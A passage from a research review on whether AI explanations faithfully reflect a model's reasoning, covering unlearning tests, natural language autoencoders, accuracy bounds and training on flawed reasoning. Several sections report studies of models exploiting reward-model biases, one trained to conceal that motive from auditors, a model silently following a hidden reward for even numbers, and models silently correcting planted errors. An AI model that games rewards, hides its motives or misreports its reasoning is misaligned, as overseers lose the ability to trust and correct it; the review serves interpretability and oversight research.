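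Tutek and colleagues tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and the question set. Inserting a mistake into the text, as Lanham and colleagues did, changed the answer for 16% to 65%, and changed fewer answers than unlearning in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests which edit only the text may underestimate how faithful the reasoning is.

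An answer could also change because the training damaged the model. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, and the altered copies gave the same answers as before to roughly 95% to 99% of other questions from the same set. But small amounts of damage add up, because a chain counts if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. On one set, removing a sentence from Llama-3-8B changed 4.3% of its answers to other questions. If a chain has about five sentences and accidental changes are independent, damage alone would change the answer for 1 − 0.957⁵, or about 20%, of chains, compared with the reported 31%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation gives 15%, compared with a reported 71%, so damage can't explain most of those changes. Tutek and colleagues add that some of the other questions may have needed the removed fact, which would make the damage look worse than it was.

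Answer leakage is a problem here too. In one published example, removing a sentence that simply stated the answer made that answer less probable. A chain could therefore count as faithful even if the model had used none of its reasons.

If the answer stays the same, the training may have failed to remove the fact, the model may have had a second route to the answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds, though damage and leakage could also make them too high. The test is also limited to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. This excludes every question where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which is where the text most clearly mattered. Zaman and Srivastava had to accept the same restriction when they applied the test to explanations that omitted a hint.

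The results again show that plausibility is a poor guide. People rated how well individual sentences supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of removing those sentences.

### Randomising the weights

A simpler test, from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), is to replace a model's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites the test's lesson that a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same output after randomisation.

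Yang and colleagues' explainer would fail the most literal version of this test. It receives only the context, so it would write the same text about a StarCraft unit however the agent's weights were changed. This version is a little unfair, because the explainer learns about the agent during training. A better version would randomise the agent, record its new decisions and retrain the explainer on them. If the retrained explainer produced the same reasons, those reasons could not have come from the original agent.

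Self-explanations have the opposite problem. Randomising all of a language model's weights destroys its ability to write, so its explanations would change whether or not they had been faithful. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, attempt to turn a model's activations directly into readable text. Their system consists of two modified copies of the model. The verbaliser receives the activation from one layer at one point in a text and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The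 measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the system explains 0.7 of the variance. The systems for three Claude models explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

This is very similar to Yang and colleagues' method, except that the second model recovers an activation instead of a decision. In both cases, the reasons also come partly from another language model. Before the reward training, the verbaliser was trained on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model might be processing at that point in the text. Without this preparation, some early versions began producing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

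Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction does not make a description true. They distinguish between identifying an activation and saying what it does. Their invented example is a description with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If the second were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only if the new wording moved the reconstruction further from the target. A false account of what the state does could therefore score as well as a true one.

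Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to the score. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score that rewarded closeness of subject rather than truth would produce this result. The claims in this experiment were also all about the input text, which anyone can check, and not about the model's reasoning. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

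The developers accept much of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026), warns that the explanations can be wrong and are harder to check when they concern internal reasoning. The researchers read the explanations for recurring themes and look for other evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

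They also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward, though the reward appears in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, calculated how this altered the reconstructed activation, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers see this as evidence that the descriptions captured a belief about the reward that influenced the choice. However, the setting is fragile, and they could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

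Šekrst and Geld agree that the state affected the choice, but they question whether it was a belief. It could have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have had the same effect.

Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check in which developers separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that says what it does, then edit the second part. If the reconstruction stayed the same, developers would mark the claim as unverified. If it changed, they would apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicted. This would catch many false descriptions, but it would not resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection to the reward experiment, where the behaviour changed as predicted but several accounts of the state remained possible.

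### How much internal evidence can establish

Internal analysis has practical limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs do not show what determines which earlier words the model attends to, so the researchers could not explain why it used the suggested answer of 4 in the cosine problem. Once the tools exist, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Natural language autoencoders are easier to read, but each one covers a single layer and generates about 500 tokens (word fragments) for every activation. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preparatory stage.

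The methods also need validation, which brings back the original problem. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers accept a replacement model because its outputs match the original's, although two mechanisms can have the same outputs. Intervening on the original model reduces this problem, because a wrong graph will tend to predict effects that do not occur. But the problem does not go away, because the features researchers change still come from the replacement. The interventions can also be unnatural. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate synonym features at six times their normal strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite.

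A policy may also have more than one true description. "It added the two numbers" is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku whichever paths it used, just as it is true of a pocket calculator. In the Dallas example, the model reached Austin partly through Texas, but the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Explaining the answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas would be correct but incomplete.

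Researchers trained another model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer and that ordinary cooking features contributed more, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The explanations "it was trying to please the reward model" and "it had acquired a habit of recommending chocolate" are both partly correct. Internal evidence need not pick out a single true explanation to count against one that names a step, such as carrying, for which researchers can find no counterpart in the model.

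### What a behaviourist would reply

A behaviourist, who judges explanations only by what a policy does, could point out that every successful intervention ended with an output. The evidence for the Texas step was that the model answered "Sacramento", and the evidence for the addition table was that it wrote 1998. On this account, looking inside a model only provides more evidence about its behaviour, under conditions that an ordinary user cannot create.

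The behaviourist could also say that better behavioural tests would often be enough. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could be ten too high or too low in any sum. The pattern of any mistakes the model makes could therefore show which method it uses. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed their account of the cosine problem partly by changing the answer the user suggested. The model's working always led to the new answer, whereas its square root stayed at 8 whatever the user suggested. Anyone with access to the model could have run that test. And if two mechanisms would never differ in any situation that matters, a user has little reason to care which is real.

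This is a good reply when people know which situations matter and can test them. It is less convincing when a policy may be hiding something, because an auditor can only try the inputs she thinks of. The developers of natural language autoencoders tested this on a version of the reward-pleasing model also trained to conceal its motive. Reading descriptions of the model's activations helped an automated auditor that had no access to the training data, but it still identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

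## Whether accuracy gains come from the policy's reasons or from the task

Few users can inspect a model's activations, but anyone with an answer key can measure whether explanations help people or models make more correct decisions. An improvement does not by itself show that the explanations are good because, as with decision recovery, it may come from help with the task rather than knowledge of the policy. A large enough gain in task accuracy even rules out close agreement with the policy.

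### How two accuracies limit agreement

Suppose each question has one correct answer. The policy is right on a share p of the questions, and the decisions that a reader infers from its explanations are right on a share q. Let u be the share on which only the policy is right, and v the share on which only the inferred decision is right. Questions that both get right count towards p and q equally, so p − q = u − v. The two decisions must differ whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on u + v of the questions. Since u + v is never smaller than the gap between u and v,

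policy agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

There is also a lower limit. The policy is wrong on 1 − p of the questions and the inferred decision on 1 − q. Even if these mistakes never coincide, both are right on the remaining p + q − 1, so they agree there. Therefore

policy agreement ≥ max(0, p + q − 1).

If the policy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly (p = 0.70) and the reader answers 80 correctly (q = 0.80), their agreement is highest when the reader is right on all 70 questions that the policy got right and on ten more, and makes the same mistakes as the policy on the other 20. They then agree on 90 questions, so at least 10% of the inferred decisions differ from the policy's. Agreement is lowest when the policy's 30 mistakes and the reader's 20 fall on different questions, because they then agree only on the 50 that both got right. With these two accuracies, agreement can therefore be anywhere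 from 50% to 90%.

Once the reader is as accurate as the policy, any further gain in the reader's accuracy lowers the highest possible agreement between them. If the policy is right 70% of the time and the reader's accuracy rises to 95%, they can agree on at most 75% of decisions. Equal accuracy doesn't show agreement either, since a reader and a policy that are both right 70% of the time could agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of decisions.

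Researchers who compare image-recognition networks with people face the same problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calculates how often two observers would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies of 70% and 80%, this is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62. An overlap of 62% would therefore not be evidence that the reader had learnt anything about the policy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines a measure that corrects for this expected overlap and equals 1 when two observers err on exactly the same cases. With these accuracies, the overlap can't exceed 90%, so the measure can't exceed (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.74. Both measures count two different wrong answers as a match, so the reader may give the same answer as the policy less often than the overlap suggests.

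*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) applies a similar argument by Zhou to explanations of agents. Zhou noted that readable rules extracted from a neural network sometimes perform better on new cases than the network does. This helps someone who plans to use the rules instead of the network, but for someone who will keep using the network and wants to understand it, the rules' accuracy on the task is irrelevant and misleading. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the reverse in simple models that matched a network's predictions closely but lost the part of its behaviour that made it more accurate. Some did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

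### Explaining a decision that was wrong

Suppose a model has to calculate 20 − 4 × 3 and answers 48 because it subtracts before it multiplies. A faithful explanation would say that the model subtracted 4 from 20 and multiplied the result by 3, and a reader who follows it will also get 48. Another explanation might say that the model multiplied 4 by 3 and subtracted the result from 20, which leads the reader to the correct answer, 8. This second explanation improves task accuracy, but it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct answers in a test of faithfulness keeps the test from preferring the false explanation.

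A faithful explanation can still improve a reader's own decisions. Someone who sees that the model subtracted first may notice the mistake and answer 8, while knowing that the model answered 48. The limits above apply to what the reader thinks the policy decided, so researchers have to make clear whether they are asking for the policy's decision or the reader's own answer.

Readers often depart from the reasoning they are given. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), weaker models read reasoning that had led a stronger model to a wrong answer. Some still reached the right answer, more often when the reasoning came from a model whose work others could generally continue easily. Some of the wrong answers may have been only formatting errors, but each time a weaker model recovered from a real mistake, it improved task accuracy by disagreeing with the stronger model.

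### When the policy uses its own explanation

The limit on agreement assumes that the explanation changes what the reader thinks but not what the policy decides. But reasoning written before a decision can change it, as it did for Mendi and Bent's assistant. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers immediately and 80% when it reasons first. A reader who follows the written reasoning to the stated answer can agree every time with the answers the model gives after reasoning. The 90% limit would apply only if someone used that reasoning to explain the answers the model gives immediately.

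An accuracy gain from a model's own written reasoning can be evidence that the model uses what it wrote. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this use directly with four sizes of Qwen3. After a model had written out its reasoning and answered correctly, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage and asked again, with all the evidence still available. Between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and the set of questions, or 38% to 63% after subtracting the effect of merely rewording the text.

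Deleting a step from the reasoning broke only 5% to 16% of the answers. The models therefore relied on the text of their reasoning, but mostly on the answer it contained.

### Faithfulness and accuracy in reasoning models

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) measured accuracy and faithfulness separately. Its benchmark has 7,186 items from seven kinds of task, including code, mathematics, legal questions and judging whether a paper deserves acceptance. Each item includes a passage of reasoning with a subtle mistake that points to a particular wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the passages, GPT-5 screened them for quality, and people checked a sample.

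A model first answers the question normally. The researchers then ask it again with the flawed passage planted at the start of its reasoning, and let it continue. They judge the two outputs by two conditions:

- Stance consistency requires the reasoning, any further explanation and the final answer to support the same conclusion. A change of conclusion is acceptable if the text identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.
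- Causal influence requires the planted passage to change the conclusion of either the model's subsequent reasoning or its final answer.

A model counts as faithful on an item only if both outputs are consistent and the planted passage had an influence. Han and colleagues excluded items where the passage supported the same conclusion as the model's original reasoning, because they expected no change there.

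For example, a model might correctly judge that a table supports a claim, and then receive a passage with one misread figure and the opposite conclusion. If the model follows the passage and answers "not supported", it is faithful on this item, although wrong. If it returns to "supported" without mentioning the misread figure, it is unfaithful. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful by this standard. Qwen3-32B was faithful on 73.3% of items and gpt-oss-120b on 27.5%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted passage. Han and colleagues suggest that a mistake in code or mathematics must be corrected before the problem can be solved, so models often fix it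 without comment.

The definition can also penalize models that correct mistakes openly. If a model points out the misread figure and returns to its original answer, its output is consistent, but neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed from the first attempt. The published formula therefore treats the passage as having no causal influence and classes the model as unfaithful, even though it did the task well. Han and colleagues found that missing influence caused fewer failures than inconsistency, so this can't explain most of the 49.7%.

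Han and colleagues then compared accuracy with faithfulness across combinations of model and task. After adjusting for some models and tasks scoring higher overall, they found a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). This is good evidence against using accuracy as a stand-in for faithfulness, though a modest positive relationship remains possible. Because the comparison uses average scores, it doesn't show whether a given model's correct answers come with more faithful reasoning than its wrong ones.

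Training for accuracy may reduce faithfulness. Two families of models had versions that differed mainly in their later training. Adding reinforcement learning to a version trained on worked examples lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues attribute this to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning is coherent. But MiMo-7B scored 58.7% after reinforcement learning alone, almost the same as the 59.3% it scored before any later training, so the reward can't fully explain the drop.

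### Explanations as examples in a prompt

Explanations can also teach a model when a prompt includes a few solved questions, each with its answer explained, before the question the model has to solve. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared explanations from different sources for this purpose. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B on six sets of questions. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had previously got wrong.

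The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models, with examples chosen at random from those mistakes.

| Questions | Examples without explanations | Model's own explanations | Explanations by GPT-4o-mini | Explanations by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 0.791 | 0.753 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI) | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.608 |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 0.587 | 0.556 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
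| Logical expressions | 0.671 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.916 |
| Causal judgement | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Average | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.770 | 0.756 |

The models' own explanations raised average accuracy by only two points and lowered accuracy on four of the six sets. Explanations by o3-mini raised average accuracy by seven points, although o3-mini was not one of the models tested and its explanations could not have drawn on their reasoning. Human explanations, available for two of the sets, scored 0.773 on common sense and 0.726 on e-SNLI, where they were the best source. On school mathematics, asking the model to reason step by step scored 0.809, higher than any of the explanations.

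Even the explanations the models wrote themselves did not describe their original decisions. The models had got these examples wrong, so Dhaini and colleagues gave them the correct answers and had them write new explanations. This made the comparison with the other sources fairer, since those also explained the correct answers. In a separate test, the models' original explanations of their wrong answers were less useful on average. This would be expected if the benefit comes from learning the task, because an accurate explanation of a wrong answer does little to show how to reach the right one.

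Dhaini and colleagues also chose the self-explanations that scored highest on faithfulness. They used two measures, which gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. One averages three tests, including whether the model identifies the question as lacking information when key words are missing. The other tests whether editing the explanation to support a different answer makes the model switch to that answer. Compared with choosing explanations at random, choosing the most faithful ones raised accuracy by 0.010 under the first measure and 0.009 under the second. Choosing the least faithful ones lowered it by 0.035 and 0.041.

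The small benefit from faithfulness suggested by these averages depends heavily on a few large changes on GSM8K. With the first measure, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.350 for Llama-70B, one of 24 combinations of model and question set. Without that result, the average gain of 0.010 becomes a loss of about 0.005. With the second measure, Llama-70B gained 0.371 on GSM8K and Mistral-7B lost 0.405. On the other five sets, the explanations that the second measure rated least faithful raised accuracy by an average of 0.028, compared with 0.011 for those it rated most faithful. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that faithful explanations are generally more useful as examples.

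The content of the explanations mattered. When Dhaini and colleagues gave each example an explanation belonging to a different question from the same set, accuracy was generally lower than with the faithful selection. The average loss was 0.038 for self-explanations, 0.064 for o3-mini's and 0.102 for GPT-4o-mini's. Explanations from a different set of questions lowered accuracy by 0.075. On sarcasm, however, swapped self-explanations raised accuracy by 0.063. In most cases, then, the models benefited from text that fitted the question, and not merely from text in the form of an explanation. But text can fit a question without describing any model's reasoning, as a textbook's does.

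### Gains from wrong or irrelevant reasoning

If accuracy depended on true reasoning, training a model on irrelevant reasoning would do little to improve accuracy. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small language models from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then give a path to the goal. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step the models wrote. The researchers trained a second set of models on examples that paired each maze and its correct path with the search steps from an unrelated maze.

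In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with artificial word problems, such as working out how many organs a salt marsh contains from the numbers of animals and organs. A program could again check each step. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze study.

| Share of problems solved | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct reasoning | Trained on swapped reasoning |
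|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes like those in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Word problems of up to 15 operations, as in training | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Word problems of exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Word problems of 20 operations, beyond training | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

In the mazes, training on swapped reasoning helped as much as training on correct reasoning, although the models trained on swapped reasoning never wrote a search that was valid for the maze they were solving. On one unfamiliar type of maze, with open, cave-like chambers, a model trained on swapped reasoning solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for its counterpart trained on correct reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the text helps, not its meaning. Their suggestion is supported by the fact that accuracy fell when they swapped the reasoning for only a small part of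 the training set, and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

On the word problems, however, the model trained on swapped reasoning did worse than the one trained on answers alone. Its 81.7% accuracy came mostly from short problems that a model can solve without writing anything out. On problems with 20 operations, it scored barely above the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering zero, whereas the model trained on correct reasoning scored 83.3%. So the maze result does not generalise to all tasks, and a high score after training on irrelevant reasoning means little without a comparison with training on answers alone.

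Puduppully and colleagues found better evidence that unreadable text can help. They broke the first 30% of the sentences in each piece of correct reasoning into fragments and put the fragments in random order. A model trained on this text solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained on answers alone. It had learnt to write its own scrambled block before the readable part, so none of its reasoning passed the check.

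A correct answer can also be weak evidence of valid reasoning in a model trained only on valid reasoning. Among correct answers to word problems, 0.5% came with invalid steps when the problems had 15 operations, and 31.6% did when they had 23, well beyond the training range. More than half of these invalid solutions contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined symbols, so the error could be found only by comparing the solution with the problem. For example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands when both are 21.

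Invalid reasoning can still be faithful. If the model did use the number of manatees, its text accurately records a mistake that happened not to matter. Puduppully and colleagues therefore say they measured whether the reasoning was a valid derivation, not whether it recorded the model's computation.

Larger models that already know a language show similar results. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes question-answering models that did better when trained on correct answers with incorrect reasoning than on correct answers with correct reasoning. The reasoning people found easiest to understand did not produce comparable accuracy.

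In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning that ended in wrong answers. Of the 48,000 solutions they collected to 3,000 mathematics problems, 22,222 were correct and 25,778 were incorrect. Models trained only on the incorrect solutions improved 94.7% as much on mathematics tests as models trained on the correct ones. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by about 21 points even on the problems for which it had been shown wrong answers.

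Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learn how to reason, for example by breaking a problem into parts and working through a long derivation, rather than memorising particular facts. They also found gains from training on problems a model could already solve. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from 1,000 unfiltered solutions than from the 421 correct ones among them, but this might be only because the unfiltered set was larger.

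### How much the quality of the reasoning matters

Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still be mostly sound. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions by one model that ended in wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten that ended in correct answers, four had fundamental flaws. One problem asked how many programmes of four courses a student can choose from six, if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. The answer is nine, because three programmes include both mathematics courses and six include only one. The model also got nine, but it did so by counting the same three programmes three times.

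Chandra and colleagues then measured how accuracy changes when the reasoning in the training solutions gets worse. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 17% on a mathematics test after training on human solutions, 23% after training on a larger model's correct solutions, and 19% after training on that model's incorrect ones. Accuracy fell to 8% when the researchers had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. So the gains from incorrect solutions probably depend on the sound steps within them.

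Familiar wording may also play a part. The small model's accuracy rose from 17% to 20% when the human solutions it was trained on were paraphrased by a language model. This could explain why a model's incorrect text can be better training material than a person's correct text, and the effect does not depend on whether the text describes how anyone reached an answer.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the way reasoning is produced can affect the accuracy of a model trained on it, even when every answer is right. Qwen3-8B solved the same 935 mathematics problems twice, first seeing only the problem and then also seeing the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrived there. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and trained a copy of the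 model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on a standard test, while the other scored 78.9%, a difference of 16.2 points. The gap was 27.2 points on harder competition problems.

Most of the loss came from the instruction. When the model could see the answer but had a neutral instruction, the loss was only about one point. Solutions written towards a known answer tended to state it early and then justify it, and the copy trained on them did the same. Training on justifications thus made the model worse at finding answers it did not already have. There was no such loss on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science. The first copy scored no higher than the original model's 95.2%, so the experiment shows that justifications can reduce accuracy, but not that honest derivations improve it.

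*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and worked out what answer each piece of reasoning would give for the new version. Reasoning that had reached the right answer to the original problem also gave the right answer to the new version 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for reasoning that had gone wrong. Correct answers therefore usually came with a correct method. But the paper checked these results against the true answers to the changed problems, not the model's own answers, so it doesn't establish that the model used the method it wrote down.

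A model's accuracy on medical questions can improve while its reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations by a stronger model. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, its accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of its reasoning steps that another language model judged to contain a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinicians who reviewed 450 steps without knowing their source each found an increase of about 13 percentage points.

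Even where both versions of the model chose the correct option, the error rate in their explanations rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Jiang and colleagues think the model learnt to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim, and that a short answer such as "D" did little to constrain the explanation. Better answers therefore don't guarantee better explanations, although Mistral-7B, which was much weaker to begin with, improved in both. These figures measure whether the explanations are true rather than whether they are faithful, since a false statement about kidneys could still accurately report a model's false belief.

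### When a gain counts as evidence

The policy's mistakes help separate what a reader has learnt about the policy from what they have learnt about the task. In an invented example, a policy answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right.

| | Correct decisions recovered (of 70) | Mistakes recovered (of 30) | Policy agreement | Reader's task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 | 9 | 59% | 71% |
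| Explanations that teach the task | 65 | 3 | 68% | 92% |
| Explanations that describe the policy | 62 | 20 | 82% | 72% |

With two options, a reader who fails to recover a mistake has inferred the correct answer, so the accuracy in the second row is (65 + 27) / 100 = 92%. Explanations that teach the task raise agreement by nine points, but the reader recovers fewer of the policy's mistakes than before. Explanations that describe the policy hardly change task accuracy but help the reader recover more than twice as many mistakes. Explanations that teach the task would therefore look better in a study that reported only accuracy, while both kinds would look somewhat faithful in a study that reported only agreement.

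The comparison with no explanations is necessary because readers and policies can make the same mistakes for unrelated reasons, as Poché and colleagues' observers did. Even if explanations clearly help readers predict the policy's mistakes, this shows only that the text contains information about what the policy decides. An explanation could help by citing a factor, like income in the loan example, that merely tends to accompany the real cause.

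If a model is more accurate when it writes out its reasoning, that is evidence that the writing helped. To show that the stated reasons helped, researchers also have to show that other text of the same length helps less, and that changing a reason changes the answer in the way the reason implies. The models trained on partly scrambled word problems would fail the second requirement for the scrambled part, because it states no reason to change.

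When explanations improve another model's accuracy, whether through its prompt or its training, that is even weaker evidence that they reflect the policy's actual reasoning. An explanation can help that model by providing a good method, a familiar style or a few correct steps, regardless of how the policy that supposedly wrote it reached its decision.

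## What tests on reinforcement learning agents have found

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of task accuracy is reward, which may arrive long after the action that earned it. A robot that drives away from its target to recharge seems to be making a mistake if one ignores what happens later. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after five steps is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, which is still more than an immediate reward of 3. An explanation that covers only the robot's present surroundings would omit the reason for the detour.

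In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) train two extra networks on the behaviour of a finished policy. One estimates the future reward that will follow an action, and the other estimates the future cost of safety violations. These estimates describe the likely consequences of an action, but they give the policy's reason for choosing it only if the policy uses such estimates to choose. Some agents do, such as a deep Q-network, which computes a value for every action and takes the action with the highest value. Other agents learn to output an action directly. For these agents, the reward that followed an action explains why training made that action more likely, but the agent may not predict that reward when it acts.

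Most of these agents also can't explain themselves, because they take in numbers or pixels and output only an action. Any verbal account of their behavior comes from a person or an external explainer, like the one Yang and colleagues trained on StarCraft. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies an exception, robot policies that write out reasoning before they move. By its definition, such a policy is mechanistically faithful only if the reasoning is a causal step between what the robot observes and what it does. A policy that writes nothing has no reasoning text to edit, so researchers have to change its situation or its actions instead.

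### Heat-maps of the screen

Before language models could write explanations, researchers often explained game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 11 papers that used such maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. The papers reported further experiments for only three of those claims.

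In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, which led to a popular claim that the agents had learnt to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways in an editable version of the game. The tunnel was still there, but its saliency rose or fell depending on its new position, so the map was poor evidence for the claim. The experiment doesn't show that the agent ignored tunnels, though, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

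In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes affected the agent's reward, often because it died early, so the score did influence its play. But the maps looked much the same in every condition, even though some changes harmed performance far more than others, so they did not show how the score affected the agent's play.

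People watching the maps also thought that enemies became more salient as they approached. But when Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the effect on saliency was close to zero. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then state precisely enough for an experiment to refute.

### From a decision tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, generate verbal explanations from an agent's recorded states and actions. They first distill the policy into a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests that ends in an action. They train the tree with DAgger, an algorithm that collects states the tree itself leads to as well as states the agent normally visits, so the tree can learn what the agent would do after one of the tree's mistakes.

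To explain a decision, the method follows the decision tree from the top down to the action and lists the tests along the way, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble. A template turns this path into text, which goes into a prompt with a description of the game and some examples. A language model such as GPT-4 then writes the explanation, with no extra training needed.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before clearing anything, while others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. In some states both strategies lead to the same action, so the action alone doesn't reveal which one the agent is following. The researchers took 20 such states from exploring agents. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of them when it had the tree path. It identified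 none when it had only a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or no record of the agent's behaviour, because it assumed that an agent in a rescue game would go straight to rescuing victims. The path gave GPT-4 information about this policy that it could not supply from general knowledge.

The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues knew the true strategies and could check the explanations against them. This also favoured the method, because a decision tree can copy a set of rules much more easily than it can copy a large neural network. The explanations might therefore be less accurate for trained agents.

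Even here, good predictions did not require a correct explanation. In another 20 states, where an exploring agent was still more than one step from its goal, the explanations gave the right goal in only five, but GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action correctly in 19. Several rooms may lie in the same direction, so a reader can predict the next step correctly even with the wrong destination in mind.

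### How false statements affected readers

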